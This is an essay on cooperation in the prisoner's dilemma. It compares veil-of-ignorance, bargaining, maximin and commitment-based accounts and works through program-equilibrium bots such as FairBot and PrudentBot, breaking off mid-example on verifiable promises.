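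Even without a veil, both players prefer this gamble to mutual cooperation. If they know their roles but can toss a coin to decide who defects, each expects 3.5. Roemer's Kantian players got only about 3.08 in this game because they have no shared coin. Something would still have to make the loser of the toss accept the result.

### When one player has more at stake

Now return to the standard payoffs and multiply Column's by 10.

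| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 10 |

Each player has the same reasons to defect as before. But the payoffs now add up to 33 if both cooperate, 40 if only Row does, 4 if only Column does, and 11 if neither does. Someone with an equal chance of being Row or Column expects half the total, so he chooses the outcome with the largest total, in which Row cooperates and Column defects. Row then gets 0, less than the 1 he gets at the Nash equilibrium.

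With a payoff of 7, the chooser didn't care which player lost. Here he always chooses for Row to lose, because Column gains much more from defecting than Row does. A player who knows he is Row has no reason to favor this arrangement.

The factor doesn't have to be as large as 10. If Column's payoffs are multiplied by *k*, mutual cooperation gives a total of 3 + 3*k*, and having only Row cooperate gives 4*k*. The second total is larger when

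4*k* > 3 + 3*k*, or *k* > 3.

By the same reasoning, the chooser sacrifices Column if *k* is less than one third. He picks mutual cooperation only when neither player has more than three times as much at stake as the other.

However, "ten times as much at stake" could mean two different things. If both players play for dollars but we record Column's winnings in dimes, the table looks exactly like the one above, and nobody should sacrifice Row because of the change in units. But Row might instead be playing for pocket money and Column for her home. A person who might be either player has to know which case she faces, and the numbers in an ordinary payoff table don't distinguish them, because they describe only how each player ranks her own prospects.

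### How many of Column's units is one of Row's worth?

Harsanyi addressed this problem with his impartial observer. In *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark set out the argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. The observer imagines that he has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances.
2. When he imagines being one particular person for certain, he ranks lotteries as that person does.
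3. He goes by expected utility even when he doesn't know who he will be.

Two sets of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that rank every lottery in the same way can differ only in their zero point and the size of their units. The observer's utility for being Row must therefore be Row's own utility on a possibly different scale, and likewise for Column. Only the relative size of the units matters to his choice. If one of Column's units is worth *w* of Row's to him, he compares these totals:

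| Outcome | Total in Row's units |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 + 30*w* |
| **Only Row cooperates** | 40*w* |
| **Only Column cooperates** | 4 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 1 + 10*w* |

The observer picks mutual cooperation if *w* is between 1/30 and 3/10. In the clerk's case, *w* should be 1/10, which turns the game back into the standard one. If Column's units really are worth as much as Row's, *w* is 1 and he sacrifices Row.

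To find *w*, he has to ask himself, for example, whether he would rather be Row with 3 or Column with 30. Binmore calls the answers to such questions empathetic preferences. In his chapter of the same book, he says that Adam expresses a personal preference if he would rather have a fig leaf than an apple, while someone who would rather be Adam with a fig leaf than Eve with an apple expresses an empathetic preference.

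Two observers could answer differently, and then they would disagree about what to choose behind the veil. Harsanyi's solution is to make people forget their empathetic preferences too. They must then form new ones, and he thinks rational people in identical situations will form the same ones. Binmore objects that ordinary people have no way of predicting what those preferences would be, and no reason to adopt them in place of the ones they have. He compares the task to a pole-vault competition "without a pole". (The choice of a prior behind a complete veil raised a similar difficulty.)

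Harsanyi also gave an argument for adding utilities that doesn't use a veil. Suppose that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms of expected utility as each person's, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everybody is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Column's numbers are multiplied by 10, her weight must be divided by 10 to keep the ranking the same. So we can't use this argument to distinguish the clerk's mistake from a real difference in stakes either.

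The economist Amartya Sen made a more basic objection, which Weymark later formalized. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries, and the theory does not establish that they measure how well off people are. Suppose a player's well-being is the square root of his utility. In the game where defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 7, the lopsided arrangement then produces a total well-being of √7 + 0, or about 2.6, while mutual cooperation produces √3 + √3, or about 3.5. A utilitarian who cared about well-being would choose mutual cooperation, but Harsanyi's observer would still choose the lopsided arrangement.

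In his chapter, Binmore defends Harsanyi on this point by using choices between gambles to define how strongly a person holds a preference. A person prefers *b* to *a* more strongly than *d* to *c* if he would give up an even chance of *a* or *d* for an even chance of *b* or *c*. Row, for example, prefers 7 to 3 more strongly than 3 to 0, because he would give up a certain 3 for an even chance of 7 or 0. Binmore accepts that other definitions are possible but thinks this is the natural one to try first. It seems reasonable for comparing one person's own gains, but the observer still needs a way to compare Row's gains with Column's.

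### Favoring the worst off

Rawls rejected maximizing an average behind the veil. His parties follow the maximin principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. Applied to individual players' payoffs, this principle favors mutual cooperation in both examples.

| Outcome | Lowest payoff when the 4 is a 7 | Lowest payoff when Column's are multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
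| **Only one cooperates** | 0 | 0 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 1 | 1 |

This looks like a better basis for the veil argument, but Rawls designed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for two people in a game, and he applied it only after those institutions had secured equal liberties and fair opportunities. He also measured people's positions by an index of "primary goods", such as income, powers and the bases of self-respect, instead of by utility, partly because he thought a liberal society shouldn't judge how successful its members' lives are by any one conception of a good life.

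Using maximin with utilities is awkward, because the numbers were defined by assuming that people maximize their average utility. If the 7 were 1,000, Row would by definition much prefer an even chance of 1,000 or 0 to a certain 3, and so would Column. The maximin chooser would still give them 3 each. Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that the principle leads to absurd decisions and that people in the original position should use expected utility instead. He later added that a policy of giving the worst off absolute priority could provoke a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that economists have often used maximin to study redistributive taxes without getting extreme results, because taxing the rich too heavily would remove their incentive to produce.

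Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks the dispute is about moral ideals rather than the technicalities of decision theory. On his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between persons, while Harsanyi assigns equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality. If he is right, the veil alone can't determine which outcome to choose, because each man built a different moral ideal into it. A player who cares only about the payoffs in his table has no obvious reason to prefer either ideal.

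Maximin doesn't always protect both players, either. It compares how much each player has, whereas the averaging rule only needs to compare gains and losses. Suppose Row is richer, so that each of his payoffs is 5 higher than the standard one.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 8, 3 | 5, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 0 | 6, 1 |

With 5 added to all of Row's payoffs, Column is worse off than Row in every cell. The maximin chooser therefore gives Column as much as he can, by having Row cooperate and Column defect. Row gets 5, although he would have had 6 if both had defected. The averaging chooser would still pick mutual cooperation, since adding the same amount to all of Row's payoffs doesn't change which total is highest.

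### Requiring that both players gain

A simple remedy would let the person behind the veil consider only outcomes that both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium. When Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10, the equilibrium gives Row 1 and Column 10. Mutual cooperation is then the only one of the four outcomes that is better for both.

But the remedy works less well if the chooser can use a lottery, or if the players meet often and can take turns. Suppose that both cooperate with probability *p* and only Row cooperates the rest of the time. Row expects 3*p*, which is more than 1 as long as *p* is more than one third. The total is

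3*p* + 30*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 7*p*,

so the chooser makes *p* as small as the limit allows. Row ends up with barely more than 1, and Column with almost 36.7. Both gain compared with mutual defection, but Column gets nearly all of it.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies before or after the coin toss. When a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7, tossing a coin to decide who defects gives each player an expected 3.5, so both are better off before the toss. But the player who loses the toss gets 0 and is worse off than at the equilibrium.

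The more serious problem is that the chooser behind the veil has no reason of his own to accept the limit. In the game with Column's payoffs multiplied by 10, he expects 20 if he sacrifices Row and 16.5 if both cooperate. Only Row minds the sacrifice, and he minds because he knows he is Row. Requiring that both players gain therefore protects Row by giving him back the knowledge that the veil was supposed to take away. The requirement is sensible when the players have to agree to a deal, since either could refuse.

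### Bargaining face to face

Under John Nash's bargaining solution, players who know their roles would strike the deal with the largest product of gains. Finding this deal doesn't require comparing Row's utility with Column's. Mutual cooperation gives gains of 2 and 20 over mutual defection, for a product of 40. The lottery that gives nearly everything to Column has a product close to zero, because Row gains almost nothing.

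Multiplying Column's payoffs by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so their order stays the same. The Nash solution is therefore mutual cooperation whether the clerk made a mistake or Column is playing for her home. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) lists three conditions that together lead to this kind of solution.

- Both players gain compared with having no agreement.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a player's utility scale doesn't change the deal.
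- If some deals that the players wouldn't have chosen become impossible, they still make the same deal as before.

These conditions allow one player to have more bargaining power than the other. The solution then raises each player's gain to an exponent equal to that player's bargaining power before multiplying the gains. Assuming that the players are in symmetrical positions gives the usual version, in which their power is equal. In this game, Column would need more than three times Row's bargaining power to move the deal away from mutual cooperation.

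Nash also supported the solution with a game in which both players state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what he asked for. Otherwise, they get only what they would have had without a deal. When both players know exactly which demands are compatible, any efficient split is an equilibrium. If they are slightly uncertain, a player who asks for a 1 percent larger gain gets 1 percent more if the deal goes through, but makes the deal less likely. In equilibrium these effects balance for both players, which happens close to the split with the largest product of gains. Because each player compares percentage changes, the units used to measure his gains don't affect the result.

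The Nash solution can select a coin toss over mutual cooperation. When defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of 7, mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, for a product of 4. Tossing a coin to decide who defects gives each an expected gain of 2.5, for a product of 6.25. Players who can bargain over lotteries would therefore choose the coin toss, as they would from behind the veil.

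Binmore insists that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical principle. He thinks that ethical decisions require comparing people's utilities, which Nash's conditions rule out. He uses the solution only to predict what individual optimizers would agree to, and thinks that whether anyone likes the result is as irrelevant as whether anyone likes 2 + 2 = 4. The solution therefore gives a defender of the veil only limited support. It gives the answer the defender wants when Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10, but only because the players know who they are and can refuse a bad deal. It also assumes that something will enforce the deal.

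### Binmore's original position

Binmore combines bargaining with the veil of ignorance. He thinks the original position is a stylized version of something people do every day to choose among equilibria, as when they decide who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes.

In Binmore's account, this habit began with sharing food. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, and bats that have found blood share it with hungry roostmates who have helped them before, in effect insuring each other. Two early humans with a similar arrangement wouldn't know who would come home with food and who would come home hungry, so each would have a selfish reason to care about both positions. Binmore suggests that people later extended this way of thinking from their own possible future selves to other people, in which case they only pretend not to know which position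 they will occupy.

The games he has in mind are repeated, so very many arrangements can be equilibria, a result known as the "folk theorem" of game theory. In an equilibrium, each player must get, on average, at least as much as he could still get if the other punished him forever. In the game where Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10, these minimums are 1 for Row and 10 for Column, the payoffs from mutual defection.

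This is a better reason to require that both players gain. Row won't cooperate round after round for an average of 0 when he can get 1 by defecting. The outcome with the highest total, 0 for Row and 40 for Column, is therefore not an equilibrium even of the repeated game. Row doesn't need a right to veto it, because nobody can make him accept it.

The players still have many arrangements to choose from, and Binmore argues that the choice depends on enforcement. In his chapter, he first imagines an all-powerful but benign philosopher-king who enforces whatever Adam and Eve agree to behind the veil. They can then accept an arrangement in which one role does much worse than the other, since each has an even chance of the better role and the king will hold the loser to the deal. If they compare utilities in the same way, they maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi said.

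Without the king, a player who dislikes the result of the imaginary coin toss that decides who is Adam and who is Eve can ask for another toss. The loser would always do so if one role paid more than the other, so the players can agree only to arrangements in which each expects the same payoff as Adam or as Eve. The best of these arrangements gives Adam and Eve equal gains over the status quo, after adjusting for how they compare each other's units of payoff.

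This is close to what Rawls wanted, but Binmore derives it without maximin. His players maximize expected utility throughout, and the result is egalitarian only because nobody can force a player who loses out to keep the agreement. He admits that this defense would require a major concession from Rawls, since it denies that we have any natural duty to keep a hypothetical agreement.

The table compares the rules in the game where Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10. One of Row's units is taken to be worth one of Column's, except under the Nash solution, which doesn't require comparing the players' units. The players can use lotteries or take turns.

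| What the rule requires | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0 | 40 |
| **Highest total, with neither below mutual defection** | 1 | 36.7 |
| **Largest product of gains (Nash)** | 3 | 30 |
| **Largest equal gains over mutual defection** | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| **Highest payoff for the worse-off player** | 3.9 | 3.9 |

To get equal gains, both players cooperate about 42 percent of the time and only Column cooperates the rest of the time, so each gains about 2.6. Maximin gives them equal payoffs, which leaves Column with much less than the 10 she would get if both always defected. Only the Nash solution has both players always cooperate.

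The egalitarian rule would also pick this outcome if ten of Column's units were worth one of Row's, since the gains of 2 and 20 would then count as equal. Binmore predicts that a society's standard of comparison will move in this direction. If someone can do better behind the veil by pretending to compare utilities differently, he expects that others will tend to copy them. The copying stops only when nobody can gain by pretending, and by then Adam and Eve get exactly what the Nash solution would have given them face to face. Harsanyi's rule and the egalitarian rule also agree then.

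Binmore argues that fairness still matters because people's standard of comparison changes slowly. When circumstances change suddenly, for example because of an invention, people divide the new gains using their existing standard, and the result can differ from what hard bargaining would produce. Over time the standard adjusts, and social evolution will "leach out all moral content" from the original position.

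Sugden, who commented on Binmore's lecture, doubts that everyday fairness involves an imaginary bargain between people who don't know which position they will occupy. At a crossroads, drivers usually let whoever arrived first go first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects others to follow it, and he thinks it spread because it is easy to learn and use. Binmore agrees that such norms evolve gradually, but maintains that Rawls and Harsanyi noticed something real about how fairness norms work. Sugden's explanation is simpler for the crossroads, but it is less clear how it would apply to a new problem in which no convention exists and one side has much more at stake.

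Skyrms (2022) notes in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future* that the usual folk theorems assume there is always some chance of another round. But human lives and societies end, and a known last round makes cooperation unravel. Skyrms describes three ways to restore cooperation.

- The players can handle only simple strategies, so they can't plan to defect in exactly the last round.
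- They settle for a strategy that is almost the best reply.
- They are uncertain whether the other player is rational or what she wants.

Skyrms thinks limits on reasoning fit Binmore's theory fairly well. Uncertainty about the other player fits it less well, because people behind the veil would then be choosing what everybody should believe about everybody else. He says this would make morality look like a way of picking an ideology, which is far from what Binmore intended.

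### What people choose

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began a series of experiments that put people behind something like a veil. Groups of five students discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one without knowing which income class they would belong to. A random draw then assigned each student a class and a matching payment. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible.

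The students' favorite principle resembles the rule that maximizes the total payoff without leaving either player worse off than under mutual defection. In the game where Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10, that rule gives almost all the gains to Column. The students' principle could protect Row better, but only if they set the minimum higher than what he could get without an agreement.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, then faced the ordinary version of the same decision. They were more likely than other participants to choose the option that did the most good overall, whether the decision was about sacrificing one person to save several,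 giving real money to charity or setting a policy for self-driving cars.

These results suggest that imagining a veil can change what people think is right and pushes many of them towards Harsanyi's answer. But the experiments tested choices of principle, policy or donation, not whether a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would cooperate after thinking about the other role. A person could choose generously as an impartial judge and still defect when his own payoff was at stake.

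An early experiment tested how unequal players move in a prisoner's dilemma, though without a veil. Skyrms reports that in 1950 Flood and Dresher had two people play the following game a hundred times, with payoffs in pennies.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Column earns more than Row both when the two cooperate and when the two defect, but moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each of them an extra half-penny. Mutual cooperation also has the highest total payoff and the largest product of gains. The players both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14.

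Flood thought this counted against game theory. Nash replied that the players were in one large game with many moves, and that a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason backwards from the last. Each player could therefore cooperate because he expected that defecting would end the other's cooperation, without needing to imagine being the other player.

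## What changes when commitments are real or can be read?

Nash explained the cooperation in Flood and Dresher's experiment by treating the hundred rounds as one large game. Players who meet only once can also turn their game into a larger one if at least one of them can make his action depend on what the other does. Both may then have a purely selfish reason to cooperate, without having to imagine a commitment they never made.

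### "I'll cooperate if you do"

Suppose Row can bind himself before the game, and Column can see what he has committed to. His best move is to commit to cooperating if and only if she does. Column then gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates. Row also gets 3, instead of the 1 he would have got without the commitment. If he had committed to cooperating whatever she did, she would have defected and he would have got 0.

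Column still prefers 4 to 3, but Row's commitment has removed the outcome in which she gets 4.

The players might also choose their commitments at the same time. The table gives Row's payoff from three rules he could adopt.

| Row's rule | Column cooperates if he does | Column always defects | Column always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate if she does** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
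| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If Column's cooperation is conditional, Row can get at most 3, which he gets by using the conditional rule too. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the larger game for both players to commit conditionally. It is also an equilibrium for both always to defect, since a player who switched alone to the conditional rule would still get 1.

Commitments must be conditional to produce mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that no one-sided promise to take or avoid an action leads to it. They credit Adam Kalai and colleagues with showing in 2010 that conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

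But these commitments alone don't guarantee the 3 in the top left cell. If each player cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, so something else has to determine which one happens.

### Dispositions that others can partly see

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treats the conditional commitment as part of a person's character. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people he believes are constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximizer" defects whenever defecting benefits him. If people could read one another's characters perfectly, constrained maximizers would get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, while straightforward maximizers would get 1 from everybody.

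Real people are harder to read than this, but not completely opaque, so Gauthier calls them "translucent". To see how well people must read each other for constrained maximization to benefit them, suppose each player independently judges the other's disposition correctly with probability *a*, and a fraction *r* of the people a player might meet are constrained maximizers.

- **Two constrained maximizers meet.** Each gets 3 if both judge correctly and 1 if neither does. If only one does, he cooperates and gets 0 while the other gets 4. On average each gets 3*a*² + 4*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² = 1 + 2*a*.
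- **A constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one.** He gets 1 if he judges correctly and 0 if he doesn't, so he averages *a*. The straightforward maximizer gets 1 or 4, and averages 4 − 3*a*.
- **Two straightforward maximizers meet.** Each gets 1.

A constrained maximizer therefore expects *r*(1 + 2*a*) + (1 − *r*)*a*, and a straightforward one expects *r*(4 − 3*a*) + (1 − *r*). The first is larger when

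*a* > (1 + 2*r*) / (1 + 4*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| **Everyone else** | 60% |
| **Half** | 67% |
| **One in ten** | 86% |
| **One in a hundred** | 98% |

People benefit from the disposition when cooperators are common, even if they are only moderately good at recognizing it, but when cooperators are rare they need almost perfect judgment to avoid the many people who would exploit them. Strangers in separate cells can only guess, so *a* is one half, and the constrained maximizer does worse by half a unit whatever the value of *r*.

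An obvious objection is that a player would do even better by seeming cooperative and then defecting. Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximizer and people judge honest characters correctly 90 percent of the time. A constrained maximizer expects 2.8. A pretender who fools a fraction *d* of the others expects 1 + 3*d*, which is more than 2.8 if he fools over 60 percent, and a perfect pretender always gets 4. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if the disposition is hard to fake. But pretenders have as strong a reason to get better at faking it as cooperators have to get better at spotting them. Binmore, who doubts that faces reveal dispositions, would expect the pretenders to do well. Even if they don't, a constrained maximizer who has won the other player's trust could still gain a unit by defecting, so he faces the same question as the traveler who has reached the city.

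Gauthier also derives the terms of cooperation from an agreement, but unlike Rawls's parties, his bargainers know their talents, possessions and aims. Each wants as much as possible for himself. The main restriction is what Gauthier calls the Lockean proviso. Roughly, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been without him, unless he must to avoid becoming worse off himself. Gains from robbery and threats therefore don't count as bargaining strength.

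When Column's payoffs are multiplied by 10, a chooser behind the veil who goes by averages sacrifices Row for Column's gain. Gauthier's Row would refuse, since he knows who he is and gets more from mutual defection. But a bargain among people who know their positions also leaves out anyone with nothing to offer, while a chooser behind the veil has reason to include such people because he might be one of them. Other people can partly see the disposition to cooperate that Gauthier describes, but the bargain that sets its terms is as hypothetical as Rawls's. Gauthier says that living by those terms brings society as close as it can get to a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but a selfish player has no particular reason to care.

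### Programs that read each other

Pretending is much harder if the other player can read exactly how you will decide. In a program game, Row and Column each submit a computer program to play for them, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. An early example was Howard's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to submit such a program. If Column submits it, Row gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting any other, because Column's program then defects.

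Even an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would submit the copy in Row's place, because Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does. In the ordinary game, his choice has no effect on hers.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and objects that it is too fragile, since even trivial differences in the code make it defect. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but someone would have to choose them in advance. Running the other program to see what it does doesn't solve the problem either, because if both programs try this, neither ever finishes.

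An alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot can't get 0, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this problem to about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

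### Why two FairBots cooperate

The proof depends on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about computer programs. Suppose these axioms prove that *if* some statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove the statement itself.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

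1. The first FairBot's code makes it cooperate if *B* is provable, and the second's makes it cooperate if *A* is provable.
2. So if both statements are provable, both programs cooperate, and both statements are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains everything needed for a proof of each.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. Anyone can establish this from the code without knowing whether such a proof exists.
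5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable.
6. Each program can therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The fifth step is the most important, and it can seem mysterious. Critch and colleagues explain the theorem behind it with the self-referential sentence "If this sentence is provable, the two programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence is provable. The programs could then check its proof, which would show that it is provable, and combine this with the sentence itself to prove that they both cooperate. Finding that proof would make them cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, they cooperate. This is exactly what the sentence states, so we have proved it. It is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate.

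The prediction that both FairBots will cooperate comes true because they act on it. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a similar story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

Mutual defection would also be consistent, but FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and no proof to defect. Critch and colleagues reverse this rule in a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot, because the same argument now produces a proof of mutual defection.

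Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs. Two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. A low limit can reduce the payoff of the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it can't find even the short proof that an opponent who always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Checking every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but a program that tries the right proof first finishes almost immediately.

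The same method shows that two conditional commitments can lead to cooperation. Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Two of these programs cooperate when the limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The reasoning also works without certainty. If each program cooperates with 95 percent probability once it has proved that the other is at least 95 percent likely to cooperate, they both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

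### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally.

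| Row's program | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These are Row's payoffs against each program Column might submit. PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three in every column.

The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms than the first. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will never find a proof that this program cooperates. FairBot could find such a proof only if its axioms were inconsistent, so PrudentBot has to assume that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption as an extra axiom for the second test. Without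 it, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate even with itself.

Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any program of this type is the best one to submit. FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, but both players must still be sure that the code they see is the code that will run. A player who showed Column a FairBot but ran a program that defects would get 4.

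### If the players know enough to reach an equilibrium

Critch and colleagues think their results might apply to organizations as well as software. Suppose two companies each adopt a policy of cooperating once they are confident that the other will. They inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Nobody enforces the statement, but each company reads it, sees from the inspection that the other will act on it, and cooperates as its own policy requires.

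Critch and colleagues also have a reply to game theorists who think this requires unrealistic openness. Players who aim for a Nash equilibrium need to know what to expect from each other. In a one-shot game they can't learn this from earlier rounds, so they need a discussion, a mediator or a shared theory, and by the end they understand each other fairly well. Critch and colleagues ask why the players shouldn't use that understanding to adopt and reveal conditional commitments, and so do better than the equilibrium.

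This question has more force in Chicken or the Stag Hunt, where a player's best action depends on what he expects the other player to do, than in the prisoner's dilemma. Because defecting dominates in the prisoner's dilemma, two strangers can reach mutual defection without understanding each other. Even if Row can reliably predict Column's action, he may not be able to tell how she would respond if he changed his policy, and a conditional commitment depends on that.

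### Knowing only how similar you are

Players may not need to read each other's full policies to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that see a single number measuring how different their policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to tell that the same code produced them both.

In the main example, which uses the standard payoffs, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference he observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, separate for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

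Suppose Row tries to take advantage by lowering his threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1. Row cooperates only if his error is at most 0.8, so he defects 20 percent of the time. Column cooperates only if her error is at most 0.9, so she defects 10 percent of the time. Row gains one unit whenever he defects, or 0.2 on average, but loses three units whenever she defects, or 0.3 on average. His payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Becoming less cooperative also makes him less similar to her, so she defects more often, and he loses more from her defections than he gains from his own.

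Hofstadter's players also relied on similarity, but only as evidence of what the others would do. Here, Row's choice of threshold changes the number Column sees and so causes her to act differently. A CDT agent can therefore cooperate.

It is still an equilibrium for both players to choose thresholds of zero or below and always defect. With a specially designed measure of difference, even quite unequal outcomes can be equilibria, as long as each player gets at least what he could guarantee himself. Under more natural measures, the best equilibrium has both players cooperate with the same probability. In the experiments, policies that started random generally learned to defect, but those that had first learned to cooperate with copies and to exploit random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

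### Contracts signed before play

Players who can't see each other's policies can still use an enforceable contract, and recent work has tried to make such contracts simpler. Zhu and colleagues add two stages to a game. In the first, each player proposes an action for himself. In the second, both players see the proposals and each decides whether to commit to them. If both commit, they must carry out the actions they proposed. Otherwise, they play the original game.

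If Row and Column both propose to cooperate, committing is like signing a contract that takes effect only if both sign, so committing can help each of them and can't hurt. If Column proposes to defect, Row can refuse to commit and avoid getting 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this larger game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to propose defection gains nothing by proposing cooperation.

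They tested this with learning agents that cared only about their own rewards. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but without a joint commitment their probability of cooperating fell to zero. Agents trained by a standard method without these stages ended up defecting. In another game, no agreement about a single round could benefit both players, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns. All of this assumes that the environment enforces the commitments, so the agents learn which agreements to make but cannot break them.

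Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes a contract under which anyone who defects gives something up. His example has two suspects agree that whoever confesses will serve six extra years. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains a player one unit whatever the other does, so any forfeit larger than one is enough. If the forfeit is two, the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
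|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating now dominates defecting for both players, and since nobody defects, nobody pays the forfeit. The contract should take effect only if both sign, because if Row alone faced the forfeit, he would cooperate, Column would defect, and Row would get 0. Fligler calls signing a dominant strategy, but he defines this by comparing the equilibria with and without the contract. In the usual sense, signing is only weakly dominant, because a player who expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

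Fligler has the forfeit destroyed instead of paid to the victim because, with three or more players, two of them could conspire. In one of his examples, the players get 7, 7 and 11 if everyone cooperates, and 16, 5 and 3 if the first player defects. Suppose the first player has agreed to pay the second 10 if he defects, which leaves him with 6 and her with 15. She can offer to return 4 of it. He then ends up with 10 and she with 11, both more than 7, while the third player gets 3 instead of 11. Destroying the 10 units prevents this, but some outside agent must be able to take them and make sure that none of the players gets them back.

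### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

An enforcer must be able to tell whether somebody broke the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. It uses these promises to look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave nobody worse off, however the players would have played the original.

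Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never choose a dominated action, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect without an agreement. If both promise not to defect, each is certain to get 3 instead of 1. One player's promise isn't enough, because the other would still defect and leave him with 0.

The idea is more useful when nobody knows how the original game will end. Suppose two countries dispute a newly navigable sea passage, and each can announce its claim or send its navy. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Each country expects to get 5, so they can't agree on a compromise.

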